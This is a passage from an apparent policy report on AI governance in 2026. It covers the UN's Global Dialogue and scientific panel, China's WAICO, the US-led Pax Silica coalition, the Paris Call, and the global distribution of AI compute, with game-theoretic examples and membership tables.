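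The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Only governments ranked first capacity-building, meaning help with skills, equipment and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. A forum where only governments vote would therefore probably give more weight to capacity-building than one where scientists and campaigners also vote.

The Geneva meeting produced proposals rather than commitments. The main one was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes as a way to connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Smaller coalitions would work on particular problems, such as detecting deepfakes or pooling compute, and others could adopt their results. Costa Rica suggested that states aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which could include shared terminology, comparable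 risk categories and compatible incident reports.

Like the layered standards described earlier, these steps would let each country set its own limits. But Chatham House concedes that the approach cannot bind the United States or China, or compete with the groups that each leads.

The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a pledge on child safety and guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and called for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also promoted a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable compute. More than 20 member states have nominated centres for a related training network, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of assessments by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues for the Asia Society.

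The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact. Its current mandate includes no sessions after that, so the Dialogue could end before the panel's three-year term does. Experts whom Tanner and colleagues brought together in July were mildly positive about the Geneva meeting. Several thought it had given governments in the Global South their first real opportunity to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract.

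On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). In the trade rounds described earlier, a deadline ended the bargaining only when negotiators believed they would lose the deal if they missed it. Guterres's deadline has no such force, because no government's authority to negotiate runs out in November 2027 and he leaves office on 31 December 2026. His successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, which belongs to the General Assembly, but could give it little attention.

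### What shared science can settle

The UN began with a scientific panel partly because governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. In *Modeling the Forms of International Cooperation* (1994), the political scientist James Morrow distinguishes such disagreements about facts from disagreements about terms. States that want to coordinate may each know something about how well the possible arrangements would work, and all would benefit from sharing what they know. But if they prefer different arrangements, each has a reason to slant what it shares.

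Suppose states A and B must choose between A's safety standard and B's. One standard catches more of the dangerous models, but they do not know which. Each state gets 2 if both adopt the better standard, 1 if both adopt the worse one and 0 if they adopt different standards. A state also gets a bonus *d* if both adopt its own standard. Only A has compared the two, using tests that identify the better one 80 percent of the time.

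If the tests favour B's standard and A admits it, both adopt B's, and A expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. If A instead claims its own standard did better, and B believes it, A expects 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + *d* = 1.2 + *d*. A gains by lying whenever *d* is more than 0.6. If the bonus *d* is 1, A would recommend its own standard whatever the tests showed. B knows this and ignores the recommendation, so A's evidence is wasted.

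An independent panel could run the same tests and publish the result, which would solve the problem of trust. Both states would then know that B's standard is probably better. But with a bonus of 1, A still expects a payoff of 2.2 from its own standard and 1.8 from B's, while B expects 2.8 from its own and 1.2 from A's. Although they now agree on the facts, each still prefers its own standard, so they remain in a battle of the sexes.

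If the bonus were only 0.3, A would expect 1.5 from its own standard and 1.8 from B's, and the panel's report would end the dispute. More accurate tests would settle more disputes, but even with perfect tests, A would accept B's standard only if the bonus were smaller than the difference in quality, which is 1 here.

The UN panel may therefore help most with narrow technical questions, such as whether a test reliably detects that a model can help someone make a weapon. It cannot determine whether an agreement should put safety or development first, because governments that accept the same evidence can still have different priorities.

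The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work. Morrow's argument supports their decision. If the panel's findings determined the terms of an agreement, governments would have more reason to influence its membership and to withhold evidence from it. The panel already depends on others for much of its information, since AI companies publish little about how they manage risks internally.

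Scientific findings can still bring an agreement closer if they change what states think they lose by waiting. The panel reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. A government that takes this seriously should expect to lose more with each year that passes without common rules. In Fearon's model, greater losses from waiting shorten the delay, even if both states still want their own terms.

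### The founding of WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. A Chinese foreign ministry official said the plan then was to start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. No country announced that it would join during the following year, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Twenty-nine countries then signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, a day before the next conference.

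China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards work for Europe's standards bodies, gives the fullest account of WAICO's structure. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit other states and international organisations as observers.

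WAICO's three priorities are now to help members build AI capacity, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN. The guidelines that officials mentioned in 2025 are not among them, although the agreement also aims to promote safe and ethical AI.

Neither account covers how the Council votes, who pays for the organisation or how many ratifications bring the agreement into force. The voting rule would show how much formal control China has. If each country had one vote, China would need the support of many other members. If votes depended on contributions, China could have a veto, as it does at the infrastructure bank. If decisions required consensus, any member could block them, but the Secretariat would gain influence because it prepares the proposals.

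Eight more countries joined by the end of July. The 37 members at that point were as follows, in SESEC's grouping.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Joined later in July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
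| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The foreign ministry spokesman quoted in the report was still talking about getting the organisation operating.

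SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members account for nearly half of the world's population and territory. Current population figures suggest about 40 percent of the population, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

The countries missing from the list show the limits of WAICO's appeal. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain and every EU member stayed out in July. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates also stayed out, although they belong with China to the BRICS group of emerging economies. Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines did not sign, unlike most of their neighbours in Southeast Asia. China had invited widely. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended that month's conference.

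### How WAICO compares with other bodies

A month before the signing, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a colleague in Brazil examined whether any existing body already filled the role China had proposed for WAICO. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares the organization's design with 14 other AI laws, declarations and institutions.

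They read a founding document or other public source for each case and scored how much it emphasised certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. They then combined five of the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

They also rated how widely each body admits members, from 0 for a club to 1 for a universal body, and how strongly it emphasises closing the gap between rich and poor countries, from 0 to 2. The formalisation score runs from 0 to 5, with one point each for defined members, a published charter, voting rules, a budget and a secretariat. The scores of seven of the 15 cases show the main pattern.

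| Case | Orientation | Breadth of membership | Development emphasis | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 AI governance initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
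| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

The bodies that admit only countries with certain shared values all lean towards rights and safety. The BRICS and African Union documents lean towards sovereignty and development, but these groups have limited membership. Guey and colleagues find that only WAICO and the 2023 Chinese initiative combine universal membership with a strong orientation towards sovereignty and development. The initiative is a declaration rather than an organisation, so they conclude that WAICO would be the first standing body to combine the two.

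The index makes that position look more distinctive than it is. It adds three principles and subtracts two, so it runs from −2 to +3, and a document that fully endorsed all five would score +1 rather than 0. UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to every member state, scores +1, only half a point below China's 2023 initiative. Whether WAICO is alone in its area therefore depends on where the boundary is set. The contrast with the EU is more robust, because WAICO still scores at least +1 and the EU AI Act stays at −2 when openness is left out of the formula.

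Another weakness of the comparison with the AI Act is that the Act is a law, while WAICO is an organisation. Founding declarations tend to be broad and agreeable, but laws have to be specific about duties. Guey and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They also acknowledge that other readers might score the documents differently, and they have not yet tested whether independent coders would reach the same scores.

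The treaty has made WAICO's formalisation score of 1 out of date, because WAICO now has a charter, a defined membership and provision for a secretariat. On the same scale it would score 2 or 3, depending on whether a secretariat counts before it has started work. A score of 3 would put it level with the UN Dialogue and Panel.

The study predicted that mostly developing countries would join WAICO, that entry would carry no political conditions, and that membership would overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mainly rich democracies that now works through the OECD. All three predictions have held up so far. Of the 37 countries, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Partnership. But these are not demanding tests, because someone who thought WAICO was simply a club for China's friends would have made much the same predictions about who would join.

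### The arguments for and against WAICO

WAICO's supporters first point to the countries missing from existing forums. 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), an article in China's state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries are seriously under-represented in it. A country can join the Global Partnership on AI only if it commits to democratic values and human rights, whereas WAICO is open to any state. Supporters see this openness as respect for sovereignty, because a government can ask for training or technology without others first judging its political system.

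They also think it is right to put development first. The figures on compute support their description of the problem, and the UN's consultations suggest that many governments share their priorities. None of the eight Western and like-minded cases in the Tsinghua-led study got the top score for development, and most got zero. China has also offered some immediate help, including training places for people from developing countries.

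WAICO also has support from outside the Chinese government. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres, at the conference in Shanghai, called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. The article also reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution for AI worldwide. Guterres has endorsed wider participation in many settings, so his attendance is not strong evidence that the UN approves of WAICO's design.

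Some of the experts whom Tanner and colleagues consulted dismissed WAICO's launch as more of an "optics exercise" than a set of commitments, and said that Chinese companies had done more for other countries by releasing open models. They also complained, wrongly, that few African countries had joined; 10 of the 29 signatories and 13 of the first 37 members were African. Their point about commitments is harder to answer, because so far the public has seen a purpose, a headquarters and a list of members, but no budget or programme of work.

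Other critics worry that WAICO will be effective and that China will control it. SESEC compares it with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and asks whether members will have a real say or end up adopting Chinese standards. Members could adopt those standards without any vote. If a ministry's staff learn to test AI on Chinese software and buy systems that fit it, Chinese methods become the easiest to write into national rules. Most members have little technical capacity, so they would struggle to develop an alternative.

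The two criticisms partly conflict, since an organisation without money or programmes will not spread anyone's standards. Even a successful WAICO would probably not force the United States to switch to Chinese standards. In the earlier model of rival standards, a great power gives up its own standard only when more than 60 percent of the foreign market uses the other one. China and the other members produce roughly a third of the economic output outside the United States. WAICO could make Chinese standards common in parts of Asia and Africa, but to pass 60 percent, China would also need much of Europe, Japan or India to adopt them.

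### Complement or competitor to the UN

Chinese officials present WAICO as support for the UN. Another possibility is what the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call competitive regime creation in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). States that are unhappy with an institution but cannot change it from within may found a new one to challenge its rules or membership.

A body that begins as a challenge to an older institution can become its partner, especially if the older institution changes in response. In energy policy, for example, the International Energy Agency admits only OECD members, and supporters of renewable energy thought it favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power. In 2009 Germany and its partners launched the International Renewable Energy Agency, which any UN member can join. Three years later the two agencies agreed to work together.

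WAICO fits Morse and Keohane's description well if the older institutions are taken to be Western groups such as the Global Partnership on AI. China and many of WAICO's other founders do not belong to these groups, dislike their membership conditions and have created a body without those conditions.

The description fits less well when the older institution is the UN. China voted for the scientific panel and already has a vote and many allies in the General Assembly. The Dialogue has made no rules for a rival to challenge. China also continues to work through UN agencies. During the ITU's AI summit in Geneva in July, a Chinese government research academy launched an international initiative to pool methods for evaluating AI models.

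But WAICO and the UN could compete for money, attention and influence over developing countries. Guterres's proposed fund would offer help similar to WAICO's, and a country that gets training and compute through WAICO has less reason to wait for the UN. Graylin and colleagues argue that China intends WAICO as a competitor, but that the content of its work is complementary. They recommend that other countries engage with it, for example as observers, and connect its programmes to the UN fund.

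This seems a fair reading of the programme, but the evidence about China's intentions is weaker. China had promised to build WAICO before the Dialogue existed, so its appearance just after the Geneva meeting does not show that China wanted to pre-empt the UN. The Shanghai conference takes place every July, and the UN chose the date of the Geneva meeting.

Guey and colleagues suggest that WAICO could play a role between partner and rival, as a caucus where developing countries agree on a position to take to larger forums. Its 38 members are about a fifth of the UN's membership, too few to win a General Assembly vote alone, but they would be a substantial part of any majority they joined. However, their interests differ widely. Brazil, Iran and Vietnam may all want cheaper compute but disagree about surveillance or military uses of AI.

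WAICO could also affect how long states take to agree at the UN. Suppose developing countries want a global agreement with generous help for development, and rich countries want one that concentrates on safety. If developing countries can get some of that help from WAICO in the meantime, they lose less by holding out. In the 60/40 dispute from Fearon's model, with a discount rate of 0.1, reducing one side's loss from having no agreement from 0.5 to zero raises the mean delay from 1.1 years to 1.5. When states do not know how much the others lose by waiting, the side that loses less is also more likely to win. WAICO might therefore get developing countries better terms at the UN but delay the agreement for everyone. If it delivers only conferences and a few courses, however, its members will need a UN agreement as much as before.

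## The United States and Pax Silica

The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel and stayed out of WAICO, but has built its own coalition. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 for governments that want secure supplies of the minerals, chips, energy and data centres that AI depends on. American officials present it as a better way to cooperate than global rules.

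### The American case against global governance

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, urged governments to reject global governance of AI. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that countries benefit from AI by adopting it, and that "bureaucracies and centralized control" would get in the way. He said developing countries were already falling behind. He also argued that a country can be sovereign without making everything itself, as long as it owns and uses the best technology for its own people.

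American officials returned to the theme on 25 June, at the second Pax Silica summit in Washington. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, criticised "digital sovereignty", meaning a country's attempt to control every layer of its technology at home. He instead proposed "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs while trusted partners specialise in different parts of the work. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, dismissed AI governance through the UN or WAICO as a "myth".

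Their argument against self-sufficiency is strong. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where a single region controls over 65 percent of the world market. The Netherlands has a near-monopoly on the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and China refines almost 90 percent of the world's rare earths. But the argument doesn't count against global rules, because countries can buy chips from one another and also agree on how to test the models that run on them.

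The United States does not object to common standards in principle. Kratsios also announced in India that NIST would help develop standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The White House called American AI "the gold standard" and offered to share it. Washington would apparently like other countries to converge on American technology and standards by buying and adopting them, without a treaty, which in the battle of the sexes game amounts to insisting on its own preferred option.

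### From seven signatories to 25

Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed the founding text on 12 December 2025, according to *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Elcano also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the founders, but neither signed that day. Qatar became the eighth signatory on 12 January 2026, MeriTalk reports. The UAE, India, Finland, Greece, Norway, the Philippines and Sweden had joined by the June summit, bringing membership to the 15 listed in the Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica*.

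Press counts of Pax Silica's members from the June summit vary widely. Combs (2026), in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, named 21. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counted 22, and Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) counted 35.

The State Department then published its own list, which showed ten new signatories of the Declaration and nearly three dozen of a separate statement on AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The ten bring the total to 25, the same figure that ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) gives for August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, which also gives 25 signatories because Taiwan takes part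 without having signed.

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirms that 35 countries and regions signed the AI statement (*Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"*, 2026). Some of them are not full members of Pax Silica. Bahrain signed only the AI statement, while Estonia signed it and became an observer, according to *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) from Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

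Membership may have grown since August. At the end of that month, *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026), a memo from Lithuania's Government Chancellery, proposed that Lithuania sign the Declaration.

### What the signatories promise

The Declaration is mainly about supply chains. The later *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, deals more directly with AI policy.

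| Subject | Pax Silica Declaration | AI statement |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | No commitment on how to regulate AI | Support for "pro-innovation" rules that encourage investment |
| Supply chains | Reduce excessive dependencies, respond to dumping and cooperate on investment security | Joint research on energy, critical minerals and chip production |
| Compute and models | Try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology | Work together to expand access to compute and improve open and closed models |
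| Exports | Cooperate in enforcing each country's own protections for sensitive technology | Explore joint exports of AI technology to partner countries |

*Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) describes the Declaration as non-binding, and the wording of both texts supports this. The signatories "believe", "seek", "endeavor" and "intend", and neither text sets deadlines, penalties, a budget or a procedure for settling disputes.

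For most members, the promise of access is probably the most valuable part. It applies only to "trusted partners", a term the Declaration does not define. Since the United States controls exports of the most advanced chips, it can largely decide for itself who qualifies.

The passage on regulation is weaker than some accounts suggest. MLex summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. In the text, the signatories say they support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment", which almost any government could say of its own laws. An earlier agreement between the United States and India sounds firmer. According to Lokmat Times' *Aim to champion pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation*, Helberg said the two countries had pledged to "adopt and mainstream" such rules. Getting 35 signatures may have required softer language.

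### Why outsiders might join

Elcano argues that Pax Silica divides the world into allies, which help build the supply chain and share in the investment, and clients, which can buy chips and models but on terms that Washington sets. In a crisis, allies would get supplies first. As the coalition grows, staying outside it may therefore put a government at a greater disadvantage, even if its policies have not changed.

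Suppose a government gets 10 a year from buying AI technology on ordinary commercial terms. A coalition then forms, and its members get 12 each. Joining would cost this government 4, because it would have to drop its cheaper Chinese suppliers, so membership is worth 8 to it. When chips are scarce, members are supplied before outsiders, so each member lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.2. With seven members, an outsider gets 8.6, and the government stays out. With 15 members, an outsider gets 7, and the government joins. It then gets 8, which is more than it would get outside but less than the 10 it got before the coalition formed.

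Some members may have joined because others did, so a long membership list is weak evidence that they prefer the American arrangement to a global one.

If the government can sign and keep its Chinese suppliers, joining might cost only 1, so it would get 11 as a member and would join immediately. This seems closer to the situation so far, because the Declaration doesn't require anyone to drop a supplier. The penalty for staying out also looks small. In the month that Pax Silica began, the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, the main rival the coalition is meant to outcompete. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* criticises the sale as inconsistent with the coalition's aims. Elcano considers the sale part of a strategy of selling older chips widely and using the revenue to develop the next generation. Elcano adds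 that American technology companies are unlikely to give up foreign markets, which limits how harshly Washington can treat outsiders.

The United States also offers partners a share of the gains. Under its AI exports programme, the Commerce Department plans to include partner countries' leading AI companies in the technology packages it promotes abroad. Other initiatives would send technical volunteers to countries that buy American AI and help finance adoption through the World Bank. These programmes resemble the transfer in the earlier example of two competing standards, although Washington decides who benefits and by how much.

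### India and the UAE keep their options open

India was not among the first signatories, which Elcano attributed to the country's lack of cutting-edge capabilities in the chip industry. It joined two months later. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, argues that the coalition was always more about AI than about semiconductors, and that the attraction for India is access. India trains and runs its models largely on chips from Nvidia and Google, and in January 2025 the Biden administration had placed it among the countries that needed licences to buy advanced chips.

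But the Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, seven months before Pax Silica existed, so India did not have to join to escape it. Membership might protect India against a similar rule in future, but only weakly, because the declaration is non-binding. Bhandari thinks the United States will have to assure its partners that it will not arbitrarily withdraw technology they rely on. The problem is how to enforce such an assurance, because a country that has built its data centres around American chips has more to lose if Washington demands further concessions.

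Bhandari therefore expects India to keep hedging. Indian electronics manufacturers depend heavily on Chinese components, and Indian AI companies may prefer cheap Chinese hardware. If India does exclude Chinese suppliers from AI, he expects it to act for its own reasons, as it did with the telecommunications company Huawei, rather than at Washington's request.

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls countries such as India, Singapore and South Korea "technological swing states". They have enough technical capacity to matter to both great powers and enough freedom to avoid committing fully to either. They can delay decisions, align with one side on selected issues, or help the two sides' rules work together. Tran argues that such states have an opening because the great powers cannot verify each other's AI, and a trusted third country could audit or certify systems for both.

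In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi company G42 proposed a system that would continuously track where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Middle East AI News reports that G42 offered it as a model for other Pax Silica members. If the United States adopted the system, the UAE would have better access to chips and some influence over the conditions that other buyers face.

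Elcano says the UAE has taken clear steps to decouple from China, while Bhandari cites concerns that it is working more closely with China on AI. Both could be true if they refer to different projects.

### The EU signs and keeps its AI Act

The EU began as a guest. According to Elcano, this suited the United States, which preferred to deal with European countries one at a time because a divided Europe has less bargaining power. On 25 June 2026, the Commission signed the Declaration for the whole EU.

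The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty", alongside a new law to strengthen its chip industry. Helberg criticised digital sovereignty at the summit the same day. The Declaration is vague enough for both sides to claim it supports their policy.

Signing the Declaration did not require the EU to change the AI Act, since the Declaration has no provisions on AI regulation. The AI statement is more awkward for Europeans. The Commission's announcement concerns only the Declaration, but Estonia, where the AI Act applies, also signed the AI statement. Estonia has not broken either commitment. It can argue that the Act encourages investment by giving companies legal certainty, and that the EU's decision to postpone the rules for high-risk systems was pro-innovation. American officials can still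 quote the statement when they press Europe for further changes.

### One member of both Pax Silica and WAICO

None of the 15 countries that had joined Pax Silica before the June summit is in WAICO. Kazakhstan, which signed the Declaration at that summit, belongs to both. According to Akorda, the Kazakh president's website, he called his country a founding member of WAICO and said he hoped to attract technology companies, "first of all, from China".

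States outside Pax Silica may also take part in American AI projects. One project, due to begin in Panama, would use AI to check cargo and speed up approved shipments. Bean notes that its second phase could include Indonesia, which has not joined Pax Silica and is a founding member of WAICO.

Belonging to both groups would become much harder if the United States made access to chips conditional on excluding Chinese equipment.

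### Plans without a budget

Bean reports criticism that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best available group for protecting American leadership in technology. The American-centred design is partly deliberate. Members sign a common declaration and then negotiate separately with Washington, which lets the United States seek something different from each of them and makes it harder for the others to bargain together.

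Bean found few tangible results after the June summit. The State Department had said in March that it intended to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for the cargo project, but the public listing showed the project's total funding as zero. According to the article, this discrepancy does not prove the money was unavailable.

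The coalition took a more specific step on 15 November 2026, when the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that the ten members agreed to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure such as ports and power supplies, and planned five working groups. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign later. A smaller group may agree on security measures more easily, but its decisions could shape the supply chain for the members that did not sign.

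Some of the burden falls on people who had no part in the negotiations. The Philippines has agreed to host an industrial hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, which could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. More than 70 organisations have formed a network to oppose it, and tens of thousands of people have protested. Opponents say it would strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. If the protests make the project politically impossible, the Philippine government may be unable to keep its promise, even if it supports the coalition.

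### The Paris Call

France has tried to organise a different group around safety. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta.

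Like Pax Silica, the Paris Call is a loose set of promises among a limited group, but it gives other governments much less reason to join. The United States can give its partners priority access to chips. The signatories of the Paris Call cannot easily keep the benefits of safety testing to themselves, because a developer that fixes a dangerous model makes it safer for customers everywhere. A government therefore loses little by staying out.

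The Call's main advantage is that companies signed it directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined although their government did not, so outsiders could test some of the most advanced American models without Washington's agreement. But the words "where appropriate" leave the companies considerable room to decide when that testing happens.

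## Who gets advanced chips and models

The United States can reward partners with chips because most of the world's AI compute is already on its territory and it controls who may buy much of the rest. Because states can divide compute in almost any proportion, they should find it easier to compromise over than a technical standard, but supply is limited. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, argues that manufacturers already produce AI chips at close to full capacity, so more chips for one country means fewer for others.

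### How the world's compute is divided

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The best recent figure for Europe is in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment.

| Country or region | Share | What the figure measures | Source |
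|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | AI compute acquired since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| China | About 10% | AI compute acquired since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| All other countries | About 18% | AI compute acquired since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| European Union | Under 5% | High-performance AI compute in 2025 | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | About 2% by 2031 | Announced projects, if companies complete them all | Europe 2031 |

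Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing capacity range from 5 to 14 percent, largely because researchers count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for comparing AI chips, by then (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the smuggled chips would raise China's share to about 9 percent. Europe 2031 gets 11 percent because it counts electricity rather than performance, and Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

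The Gulf states matter more for the data centres they plan to build than for those they have now. Europe 2031 lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the UAE and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. Their combined capacity would be more than a quarter of the 30 gigawatts that all the world's AI data centres had at the start of 2026, but only about 2% of the 370 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031.

A country can host AI data centres without owning them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is abroad. A government that hosts an American data centre can tax it, inspect it and insist on local partners. But as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, the government still depends on foreign suppliers for new chips and model updates.

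Governments also disagree on what a fair share would be. Europe produces about a quarter of the world's income, so a split by income would entitle it to five times its present share. Europe 2031 describes a scenario in which Europe reaches 15 percent by 2031 instead of about 5. About nine of the extra percentage points would come from the United States and only 1.5 from China, so Europe would need export licences from the country that would lose most.

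### From country caps to separate deals

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to an explicit, published division of the world's chips. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Every other country, including India and the UAE, had a default cap of roughly 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, which it could double by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's. Companies that passed a security review could build more, but with no more than 7 percent of their compute in any one capped country.

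These limits were tight. By December 2025 a single data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 newer and more powerful chips, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

After protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It has since negotiated with countries one at a time, as it does within Pax Silica. When caps are published, every government knows what it will get for aligning with Washington, and it is awkward for Washington to offer one of them better terms, whereas under separate deals no buyer can be sure that a rival has not got a better one.

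The Gulf states benefited from this change. The UAE agreed during Trump's visit in May 2025 to host a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and in November the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips each. The Gulf's advantage is speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, and that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site around $550 million. They would prefer the United States to build in democracies, partly because countries that host compute gain influence over how companies use it. Their estimates do not account for the war with Iran, which has publicly threatened OpenAI's data centre in the UAE.

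Washington has repeatedly changed the terms for selling advanced chips to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier limits. That summer it allowed them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it approved sales of the much stronger H200 for 25 percent, and in January 2026 it capped sales of each such chip to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

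The Chinese government then limited its own companies' access to H200s. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the stockpile would add around 30 percent to China's existing computing power, which Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies is 2 million H100-equivalents.

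The AI exports programme, set up by executive order in July 2025, also gives Washington some influence over how other countries use their chips. Each package combines chips, data centres, models, security and applications, so a buyer increases its share of compute but runs American models on it.

### The rules in late 2026

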